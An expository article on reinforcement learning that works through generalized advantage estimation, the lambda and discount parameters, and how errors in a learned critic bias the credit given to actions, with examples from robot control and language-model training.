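# How errors in a learned critic bias credit in generalized advantage estimation

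## What is a critic, and why does training use one?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score called the reward. Many such systems have two neural networks, a policy (or actor) that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The training procedure uses the critic's predictions to decide which of the policy's actions to make more likely. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a common method for combining these predictions with the rewards the system actually collected. Because the critic is a learned approximation, its predictions contain errors, and these errors carry over into the signal used to train the policy.

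### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learning system called the agent acts in a series of steps. At each step, it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is a single number. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to a terminal state. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the agent's goal as maximizing expected return, so the designer has to express everything they want through the reward.

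Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The state was 33 numbers describing the robot's body, and each action set the torques at its joints for the next hundredth of a second. The reward at each step was the forward speed, minus small penalties for effort and hard impacts, plus a constant 0.2. An episode ended after 2,000 steps, or sooner if the robot's centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres. They added the constant because the policy might otherwise have learned to fall over as quickly as possible to avoid the penalties.

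For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action is a token (a word or part of one). The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A response of a thousand tokens then has a thousand actions but only one reward. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of those actions deserve credit for it.

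### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. For any action that the policy took, calculus supplies the direction in parameter space that would make the same action more probable in the same state: the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log π(a | s). The method multiplies each of these gradients by a credit signal Ψ and adds up the results over the steps t of an episode:

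g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here E stands for the average over episodes. Positive credit makes an action more likely, and negative credit, or blame, makes it less likely.

Several choices of Ψ give the same expected gradient. The simplest is the return that followed the action. It is unbiased, meaning that averaging over unlimited episodes leaves no error. It is also very noisy, because it depends on every later action and on chance events in the environment. If the robot takes a good step and stumbles two seconds later, the good step receives a poor return. If a language model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake receives the same credit of 1 as the correction. These errors in credit cancel out over enough episodes, but Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance, or sampling noise, grows with the length of the task.

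More data reduces variance, but no amount of data removes bias. The same paper describes bias as more pernicious than variance, because training with a biased gradient can converge to a policy that is not even locally optimal. Much of the design of these methods is aimed at reducing variance without adding too much bias.

### Subtracting a baseline

One reduction in variance costs no bias at all. Before multiplying, the method may subtract from the return any quantity b(s) that depends on the state and not on the action. To see that this baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, fix a state and average the subtracted term over the policy's actions:

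E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s)

= b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s), because π ∇ log π = ∇π

= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero.

Subtracting a baseline can make the gradient estimate less noisy, as a small example shows. Suppose that a policy picks between two actions with equal probability, that the first always returns 101 and the second 99, and that a single parameter sets the log-odds of the first. The gradient of the log-probability is then +½ for the first action and −½ for the second. Without a baseline, one sample gives a gradient estimate of either +50.5 or −49.5, and these average to the true gradient, +0.5. With a baseline of 100, the credits become +1 and −1, and every sample gives exactly +0.5.

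Sutton and Barto show the effect of a baseline on a corridor of three states in which every move gives a reward of −1. Adding the baseline made learning much faster and let the policy use a step size sixteen times larger than the best one without it. The baseline was a single learned number for the whole corridor. In larger tasks it should vary with the state, because in some states every action leads to a high return and in others none does.

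### Value, advantage and the critic

The natural baseline is the true value V(s), the average future reward from state s if the current policy continues. Write Q(s, a) for the same average when the first action is a. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose a language model is halfway through a problem that it solves 60% of the time from that point. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the true value of that state is 0.6. A token that raises the chance of success to 80% has an advantage of +0.2, and a mistake that cuts it to 10% has an advantage of −0.5. Using the advantage as the credit signal gives almost the lowest variance possible, according to Schulman and colleagues, and it makes an action more likely exactly when the action is better than average.

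In all but the smallest tasks, nobody knows V(s), so training needs an estimate. The critic is a network that learns this estimate, V̂(s). Its error, e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s), is positive where the critic overestimates a state's value. If the critic serves only as a baseline, so that the credit is the observed return minus V̂(s), the proof above applies however wrong the critic is. The only harm from a bad critic is then that training needs more samples.

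### The TD error and bootstrapping

A baseline leaves all the noise that comes after the action. To remove some of that as well, the method can stop counting rewards after one step and let the critic predict the rest. The result is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The discount γ is a factor from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. When γ is below 1, V, Q and A are averages of discounted rewards. There is no reward in the middle of a language model's answer, so with γ = 1 the TD error there is the change in predicted success from one token to the next. Bootstrapping means using the critic's prediction in place of rewards not yet counted.

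If the critic is exact, the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Averaging over the next state s′ gives

E[ δ | s, a ] = E[ r + γ V(s′) | s, a ] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

Now let the critic be V + e. The same average becomes

E[ δ | s, a ] = A(s, a) + γ E[ e(s′) | s, a ] − e(s)

The extra terms are zero everywhere only if e(s) equals the discounted average error of the next state, whichever action the agent took. At the end of the episode, the critic's value is zero by definition, so its error is zero too. Working backward from there gives e(s) = 0 in every state, so only an exact critic meets the condition. The term −e(s) doesn't bias the policy gradient, since it is a baseline, but the error at the next state depends on where the action led and can favour one action over another.

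Sutton and Barto make the same distinction. In their account, bias enters only through bootstrapping, and they don't call a value network a "critic" if it is only a baseline, though PPO users commonly use the term in both cases. GAE falls between using the value network as a baseline and bootstrapping from it, because it sums TD errors over many steps, with less weight on later ones.

### How a critic learns

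Training a critic is a regression problem. Schulman and colleagues minimized the squared difference between V̂(s) and the discounted return that followed each visit to s. The average return minimizes the expected squared error, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data from a fixed policy would learn the true value. The target can instead include the critic's own predictions, as in r + γ V̂(s′). Schulman and colleagues also tried a multi-step target of this kind and noticed no difference in performance.

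A critic can improve by learning from targets based partly on its own predictions. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, compares this to the blind being led by the "slightly less blind", because each target includes one real reward that the old prediction lacked and so tends to be a little more accurate. He adds that the method converges to correct predictions under fairly general conditions, but one of his working assumptions is that the policy stays fixed, and the policy changes during training.

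Barto also works through the case of a single reward at the end of a task, as with the language model above. The critic starts by predicting zero for every state. In the first successful episode, every TD error is zero until the last step, where it is 1, so only the final action receives credit. The critic now predicts something above zero, say 0.3, for the state just before the reward. In the next successful episode, the action that led into that state receives a TD error of 0.3, and the final action receives 0.7. Over many successes, credit reaches earlier and earlier actions, until the critic predicts the reward from the start and the TD errors shrink to zero. An early action can thus receive credit immediately, long before the reward arrives.

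The order of updates also matters. The 2015 experiments updated the policy using the old critic, then updated the critic. If the critic had been updated first and had fitted the latest batch perfectly, every TD error in the batch would have been zero, and the batch would not have changed the policy.

### Proximal policy optimization

Most of the experiments on critic error use proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular for learning from a policy's own fresh data. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and computes credit for every action, usually with GAE. It then makes several passes over that batch, updating the policy with the credit and the critic with a squared-error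 loss, and then repeats the process with a new batch. Repeated passes over the same data can change the policy far too much, so PPO clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Once an action with positive credit is 20% more likely than before, or one with negative credit is 20% less likely, moving its probability further in that direction doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second average is negative because the unclipped version ended up worse than random on one task. Clipping limits the size of an update but doesn't correct the sign of the credit, which comes from the advantage estimate.

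### From pole balancing to GAE

The split between actor and critic is older than deep learning. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system of two neuron-like elements that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track, which could come long after the mistake that caused it. One element learned which way to push. The other, the adaptive critic element, learned to turn the rare failure signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation. *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, by Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, explains that it did this, in effect, by learning which regions lie close to failure. Ronald Williams separately developed the return-based policy gradient and its baseline in 1987 and 1992. During the 1990s, methods that learn the values of actions and need no separate policy largely replaced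 both approaches.

Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, gave the actor a decaying memory, or trace, of its recent actions, so that later TD errors still affect the credit those actions get. The abstract of the journal version, *An Analysis of Actor-Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (Kimura and Kobayashi, 2000), reports that such an actor follows the gradient of the actual return and can learn a fairly good policy even with a critic that would be "hopelessly inaccurate" for conventional actor-critic methods. In their tests, which included pole balancing, an accurate critic greatly sped up learning.

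Schulman and colleagues credit Kimura and Kobayashi with an earlier version of the GAE formula. In 2015, they analyzed it more generally and demonstrated it with neural networks of more than ten thousand parameters, on walking robots and on a robot that had to stand up from lying on its back. In the standing task, learning with a critic worked better than learning with a baseline that depended only on the time step. They left for future work the question of how error in the value estimate relates to error in the policy gradient.

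## What do lambda and the discount each trade away?

Lowering either of GAE's two parameters, λ and the discount γ, makes the credit signal less noisy because events long after an action count for less, but it can also bias the signal. A λ below 1 relies more on the critic, so the bias it adds depends on how wrong the critic is. A discount below 1 shrinks delayed rewards, so it can add bias even when the critic is perfect.

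### From k-step estimates to a single sum

The TD error counts one real reward and leaves the rest to the critic. Schulman and colleagues generalize this by counting k rewards. The one-step and two-step estimates of the advantage are

Âₜ⁽¹⁾ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ

Âₜ⁽²⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁

The value of the middle state, V̂(sₜ₊₁), appears in δₜ with a plus sign and in γδₜ₊₁ with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens for any k:

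Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

= rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

Only two critic values remain in the k-step advantage estimate. The term −V̂(sₜ) is only a baseline. The term γᵏV̂(sₜ₊ₖ) replaces all the later rewards, and errors in it can bias the gradient. A larger k usually reduces this bias but adds noise. Once the k steps reach the end of the episode, the term is zero.

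GAE doesn't pick a single k. It averages all the estimates, giving each one λ times the weight of the one before:

Âₜ = (1 − λ)( Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + … )

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. At λ = 0.95, the one-step estimate gets 5% of the weight, the two-step estimate 4.75%, and so on. If the episode has n steps left, every k-step estimate with k ≥ n is the observed return minus the baseline, and together these get the remaining weight, λⁿ⁻¹.

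The average simplifies. The TD error δₜ₊ₗ appears, multiplied by γˡ, in every estimate that is more than l steps long. Those estimates have a total weight of (1 − λ)(λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + …) = λˡ. So

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

A program can compute the advantage estimates in one backward pass through the episode, using Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁. Setting λ = 0 gives the TD error alone, and λ = 1 gives the observed return minus the critic's value.

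### A short episode by hand

Suppose a language model answers a problem correctly in four steps, each of which counts as one action. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, and γ = 1. The critic's predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the start, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after the first three steps.

| Step | Value before | Value or reward after | TD error | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.95 | Credit, λ = 1 |
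|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.68 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.40 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.1 |

For λ = 0.95, the calculation works backward from step 4, which gets 0.1. Step 3 gets 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.395, and earlier steps follow the same pattern.

Step 1 gets blame at λ = 0 and credit at the two higher settings. If the critic is exact, the step was a mistake with a true advantage of −0.2, and later steps corrected it. At λ = 1, the step gets +0.5 in the 30% of continuations that succeed and −0.5 in the 70% that fail. These average to the correct −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.46. At λ = 0, the step gets −0.2 every time.

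Now suppose the critic is wrong about one state, the one after step 1, where the true chance of success is 0.6, not 0.3. The step's true advantage is then +0.1. At λ = 0, the step still gets a credit of −0.2 every time, however much data the system collects. At λ = 1, its average credit is the correct +0.1. At λ = 0.95, the critic's error enters the first TD error at full weight and the second with the opposite sign at 95% of that weight, so only 5% of the critic's error remains and the average credit is +0.085.

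Even at λ = 1, the critic affects how credit varies within a single answer. All the steps share the same return, so the difference in credit between neighbouring steps equals the difference between the critic's values, which is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for steps 1 and 2. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, gives this identity and adds that with λ below 1 the difference also depends on the credit of later tokens. Over many answers, the critic's errors at λ = 1 still average out.

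### Estimators that add no bias

Schulman and colleagues give a precise condition for an advantage estimate to be safe. Write Aᵧ and Qᵧ for the advantage and action value computed with discounted rewards. An estimator Âₜ is "γ-just" if

E[ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ Aᵧ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

A γ-just estimator produces the right gradient on average, though it can be far off on any one step. One sufficient condition is that it has the form Qₜ − bₜ. Qₜ may depend on everything that happens later, but its average for a given state and action must equal Qᵧ(sₜ, aₜ). The baseline bₜ may depend only on the current state and what came before it. The discounted return minus V̂(sₜ) has this form however inaccurate the critic is, so GAE at λ = 1 is always γ-just. The TD error has this form only if the critic is exact.

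With an exact critic, GAE is γ-just at every λ. The average TD error at a later step is the policy's average advantage there, which is zero by definition, so changing its weight changes only the variance of the estimate. Lowering λ can reduce that variance substantially. An exact critic's TD errors are also uncorrelated, so their variances add. If γ = 1 and each TD error in a 1,000-step episode has variance v, the first action's credit has a variance of 1,000v at λ = 1 and about 10v at λ = 0.95.

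Bootstrapping can also reduce noise in the critic's own training. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) proves that, for a fixed policy and a critic that stores a separate value for each state, the variance of bootstrapped value estimates eventually settles at or below that of estimates from full returns. When sampled paths lead to different states, averaging the values of those states pools the experience collected from each. This pooling doesn't reduce the variance if every path leads to the same state.

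The main difference between the parameters is that a discount γ below 1 adds bias even when the critic is perfect, while λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong. A γ-just estimator gives the right average for a gradient built from discounted advantages, but that gradient is itself biased when the aim is to maximize total undiscounted reward, as it is in the 2015 paper. A perfect critic doesn't remove this bias because it predicts the discounted return. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They think this is likely because λ adds far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

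The discount also sets the scale of the values the critic has to learn. A steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Changing λ does not change the true value.

### Which delayed effects each parameter drops

To see what is lost, Schulman and colleagues split the advantage up by delay. Their response function measures how much an action changes the average reward l steps later:

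χ(l; s, a) = E[ rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ] − E[ rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ = s ]

For a walking robot, a reckless lunge might have a positive response for the first few steps, while it adds speed, and a large negative response a second later, when the robot falls. The discounted advantage is the weighted sum

Aᵧ(s, a) = Σₗ γˡ χ(l; s, a)

The discount mostly removes effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action. At γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

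GAE's weights (γλ)ˡ have a shorter horizon of 1/(1 − γλ), or about 17 steps at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. But these weights apply to TD errors, and a change in the critic's prediction can give an action credit long before the reward arrives, as in Barto's example.

Suppose a rare action causes a reward of 1 to arrive 300 steps later, in a task with no other rewards. If the aim is to maximize undiscounted reward, the action should receive a credit of 1. The table shows the credit it would actually receive, depending on when the critic's prediction rises to reflect the coming reward.

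| Setting | Prediction rises at once | Rises 10 steps later | Never rises before the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 1, λ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.0000002 |
| γ = 0.99, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00000001 |

Lowering λ removes none of the credit here if the critic predicts the reward immediately, but almost all of it if the critic never does. Lowering the discount to 0.99 removes 95% of the credit whether or not the critic predicts the reward.

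### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested how lambda and the discount affect learning on four simulated tasks. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities.

The simplest task was balancing a pole on a cart. Each batch contained 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over 21 random seeds. After 20 updates, intermediate values did best, with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99.

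The experiments on the two-legged walking robot used batches of 50,000 steps and averaged results over nine seeds. The best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. At 0.01 seconds per step, these values give a discount horizon of one to two seconds and a GAE horizon of about 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. After 1,000 updates, or 5.8 days of simulated experience, the robot had a fast and stable gait.

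The other two tasks needed more computation, so the comparison was narrower, with five seeds per setting and γ fixed at 0.995. A four-legged robot learned to walk better with λ = 0.96 than with λ = 0 or with a baseline that depended only on the time step. In the standing-up task, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

The GAE paper concludes that a λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually works best and that λ = 0 leads to "excessive bias and poor performance". Its experiments measured the robots' performance but not the bias in the gradient, so bias is an inferred explanation for the poor results at λ = 0. Training with λ = 0 does not always fail. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks using only the one-step TD error as credit, and the policies still improved.

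### Actions that pay off late

A discount below 1 systematically gives too little credit to actions whose benefits come late and too little blame to actions whose costs come late, such as the robot's lunge. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give a minimal example. In the starting state, one action earns +1 at once, and the other leads to +2 two steps later. At γ = 0.5, the delayed reward is worth only 0.5, so training with exact values drives the policy towards the action that earns +1. That policy maximizes discounted reward but earns the lowest possible total reward. A larger γ fixes this example, but a longer delay brings the problem back. At γ = 0.99, training still favors the +1 if the +2 takes 69 steps or more to arrive.

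Something similar happened in a language model. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes PPO training in which each kind of reward had its own discount factor. A low discount factor worked well for a repetition penalty because the penalty then fell on the repeated tokens. When the researchers lowered the discount factor on the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that didn't seem to lead straight to the answer. They used λ = 1, so bootstrapping can't have caused this.

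Discounting a single final reward also penalizes length, because the return at the start of an answer shrinks with every extra token, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. At γ = 0.999, the return at the first token of a correct 1,000-token answer is about 0.37. Some researchers discount on purpose to shorten answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted training matched the accuracy of undiscounted training with shorter answers. The match is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose only from discount settings whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's. On a small model, lower values of γ reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers discounting to a per-token penalty,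 which can teach a model to stop before solving the problem. It also warns that discounting makes distant rewards less influential.

### An update that is not a gradient

One defence of the discount is that the designer may really want to maximize discounted reward. But the usual update doesn't follow the gradient of that objective either. The true gradient contains the discount twice:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Qᵧ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

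The discount inside Qᵧ shrinks each reward according to how long after the action it arrives, while the outer factor γᵗ shrinks the whole update according to how late in the episode the action occurs. Most implementations keep the discount inside Qᵧ and omit the outer factor.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identified this omission in several popular methods. He illustrated it with a task in which the best action rises steadily during the episode but the policy must use the same average action throughout. With discounting, the best compromise favours the early steps. The methods with the outer factor reached that compromise, while those without it settled near the middle, as if there were no discount. Thomas argued that the usual update is closer to maximizing average reward per step, and he proved this for some tasks that never end. He didn't recommend restoring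 the factor in general. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would get less than 1% of the weight of an action at the start, so training would ignore most of the data. He called the corrected methods "of little practical value" until they could be made to use data more efficiently.

Nota and Thomas then asked whether the usual update is the gradient of some other objective, and proved that in general it isn't. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the policy continues with probability p₁ or else ends the episode with nothing. In the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂ or else gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. Writing p′ for the derivative of a probability with respect to its parameter, the two components of the update are

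F₁ = γ p₁′ p₂ and F₂ = p₁ p₂′

If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of a smooth function with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, differentiating F₁ by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁. The first gives γp₁′p₂′ and the second gives p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1. They differ because the reward is one step away from the first state and immediate in the second, so the update counts the same reward at two different values.

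This alone does no harm. As long as γ is above 0, both components are positive, and training still reaches the best policy. Problems can arise when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In another example, γ = 0 and a single parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state. The good action earns +1 in the first state, then −2 in the second, and finally +100. The bad action earns the same amounts with the signs reversed. Because γ = 0, the update depends only on immediate rewards, so it favours the good action in the first state and the bad one, twice as strongly, in the second. Training therefore moves towards always taking the bad action, which earns −99 in total instead of +99. The outer factor would have prevented this, because at γ = 0 it removes every update after the first step. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 and above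 if episodes are long enough.

The theorem covers only the average update over whole episodes, with exact action values. PPO improves a temporary objective built from each batch, using a real gradient of that objective. But the objective changes with every batch, and the theorem doesn't establish what the whole sequence of updates optimizes.

### Why it works in practice

Nota and Thomas accept that methods without the outer discount factor have been effective, but leave open why. All eight policy gradient algorithms in the popular software library they reviewed omit the factor.

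*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the usual update equals the gradient of total undiscounted reward minus an error of at most a constant times (1 − γ), so the error is small when γ is close enough to 1. If γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the step size shrinks, the update has the usual convergence guarantees for undiscounted reward. But the constant can be large when episodes are long, so the error may still be large at γ = 0.99.

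*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual update with the true gradient of discounted reward. When every state has its own parameters and can occur at the start of an episode, the usual update still converges to the best discounted return. This result doesn't cover the −99 example, where states share parameters. For more general policies, the paper proves that the gap between the two directions shrinks at least in proportion to (1 − γ). In small neural network experiments using GAE with λ = 0.95 and ten seeds, training with and without the outer factor became more similar as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, leaving the factor out sometimes made learning faster.

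Zhang and colleagues tested policies on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. They scored the policies on undiscounted reward and tried five discounts from 0.95 to 1. The best discount was always below 1, even though only γ = 1 matches the score. Lower variance explains some of this, but a further test suggested that the quality of the critic also matters. They gave the critic extra sampled transitions to average over, which should have made its training targets less noisy. At γ = 1, this made performance significantly worse in four of the six tasks, which suggests that the critic's predictions were poor in states outside its training data. At γ = 0.99, the extra samples mostly did no harm. So a lower discount adds its own bias but can also make the critic easier to learn, and can improve the policy overall.

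They also restored the outer factor and scored policies on discounted reward, the objective for which that factor is correct. Ordinary PPO still did better in 8 of 12 tasks, each of which paired one of two robots with a discount. They attribute this to late steps being useful training data when they resemble early ones. To test this, they reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, which made late steps misleading as training data. Ordinary PPO then did much worse than the version with the outer factor in 10 of the 12 tasks. Its success therefore depends partly on the task, since a robot walks in much the same way at the end of an episode as at the start.

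### Language models usually drop the discount

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Answers have finite length, so their returns stay finite without a discount, and long answers are not penalized. With γ = 1, the outer factor is always 1, so omitting it changes nothing. However, much of the older convergence theory assumes a discount below 1. Lee and Ryu (2025) proved a version of the policy gradient theorem for the undiscounted case in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*. The theorem requires finite values and a policy that gives every action some probability, and language model training normally meets both conditions.

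Without a discount, λ alone controls the tradeoff between bias and variance, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes. Some projects avoid the critic's bias entirely by setting both λ and the discount factor to 1, as *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes. With no discount and λ = 0.95, GAE's horizon is 20 tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, the last TD error, which contains the reward, has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³ in the first token's advantage, so that token's credit comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions.

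## Which actions does a wrong critic credit or blame?

When λ is below 1, a wrong critic gives too much credit to actions that lead to states it overrates, and too little to actions that lead to states it underrates. Its error in the state where the agent chose the action has no such effect on average, because it shifts every available action's credit by the same amount. How much errors in later states affect the credit depends on λ, the discount and how many steps the errors last.

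### Separating the error from the advantage

Write the critic as V̂ = V + e, where V is the true value at the discount used in training, and write δ* for the TD error that an exact critic would give. As before, the critic's error adds two terms to the TD error:

δₜ = δ*ₜ + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

GAE adds up these TD errors with weights (γλ)ˡ, so

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δ*ₜ₊ₗ + Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [ γe(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) − e(sₜ₊ₗ) ]

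The first sum is the credit from an exact critic, and it averages to the true advantage at every λ. In the second sum, the error of each later state appears twice. For the state m steps after the action, it appears once in the TD error of the step that enters the state, with weight γ(γλ)ᵐ⁻¹, and once in the TD error of the step that leaves it, with weight −(γλ)ᵐ. Together these make

γ(γλ)ᵐ⁻¹ − (γλ)ᵐ = γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ᵐ⁻¹

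The error of the present state appears only once, with weight −1. The error at the end of the episode is zero. Averaging over everything that can follow the action gives

E[ Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ ] = A(sₜ, aₜ) − e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ E[ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ]

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language model agents, derives this identity for episodes of unlimited length. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for episodes of fixed length. Both derivations assume that the current policy generated the data, and the second also requires the critic to be fixed before the episode starts.

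### A bonus for reaching overrated states

The term −e(sₜ) depends on the state but not on the action, so it is a baseline and drops out of the average gradient. The last term does depend on the action, because the action affects which states come next. This term has the same form as a discounted return, so on average the policy changes as if the agent received an extra reward of γ(1 − λ)e(s′) each time it entered a state s′, with these extra rewards discounted by γλ. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, entering a state that the critic overrates by 0.2 adds 0.01 to the reward, and entering one that it underrates by 0.2 subtracts 0.01.

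The first action gets this bonus because the TD error that offsets the overrating comes only when the agent leaves the overrated state, and when λ is below 1, that later error has less weight in the first action's credit. The longer the agent stays among overrated states, the smaller that weight becomes.

This bonus is discounted more steeply than a reward that a designer might add, so with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 it mostly affects actions within about 20 steps of the overrated state. Unlike such a reward, it also changes during training, because e depends on both the critic and the current policy.

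Schulman and colleagues describe GAE in terms of reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Reward shaping replaces the reward with

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. If the return uses the same discount γ, the added terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ(sₜ). Every advantage therefore stays the same, however badly someone chooses Φ. The TD error is exactly this shaped reward with the critic as the potential, but GAE adds up the shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. The terms no longer cancel, and the choice of potential starts to matter. Collecting the critic's values gives

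Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [ rₜ₊ₗ + γ(1 − λ)V̂(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁) ] − V̂(sₜ)

GAE discounts the observed rewards more steeply and compensates by adding a small share of the critic's value at every step. That value is the true value V plus an error e. On average, the share of V exactly replaces what the steeper discount removed, so the share of e remains in the credit as the bonus.

The steeper discount cuts off only noise if the critic is exact, and Schulman and colleagues hope this partly holds for an approximately correct critic. When the critic is wrong, the discount also cuts off corrections to the critic's errors.

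### Only differences between futures matter

Anything that adds the same amount to the credit of every action in a state is a baseline, so the bonus from the critic's error changes the average gradient only if it differs between the available actions. If the critic overrates the states after actions A and B by the same amount and for the same number of steps, the average gradient stays correct.

Su and colleagues show this in a task with two steps and two actions, + and −, where the agent receives a reward of 1 if it chooses the same action twice. In one of their tests, the policy chooses + with probability 0.69 at both steps. The true value is then 0.69 after a first + and 0.31 after a first −, but the critic predicts 0.5 for every state. At λ = 0, the first action always gets zero credit because the critic's prediction doesn't change. Only the second action contributes to the gradient,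 so the gradient is half its true size. For other values of λ, the fraction of the gradient lost is (1 − λ)/2. In their formula, the bias depends on the critic's two errors, here −0.19 and +0.19, only through their difference, so it would be zero if both errors were +0.19.

The critic in this example keeps the states in the right order but shrinks the gap between a good state and a bad one, so the better action gets too little credit. In *Start Classifying* (2026), a language model's critic made the same kind of error on a larger scale, overrating partial answers that were likely to fail and underrating those likely to succeed.

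The bias also depends on how long an action influences the critic's error. Su and colleagues extend their example to longer episodes, in which the agent earns a reward each time it repeats its previous action. The state records only the time and the last action. After two steps, the state no longer depends on the original action, so the critic's average error is the same whichever action the agent took. The bias in that action's contribution to the gradient therefore depends only on the difference in the critic's error between the actions one step later, multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, that is 5% of the difference.

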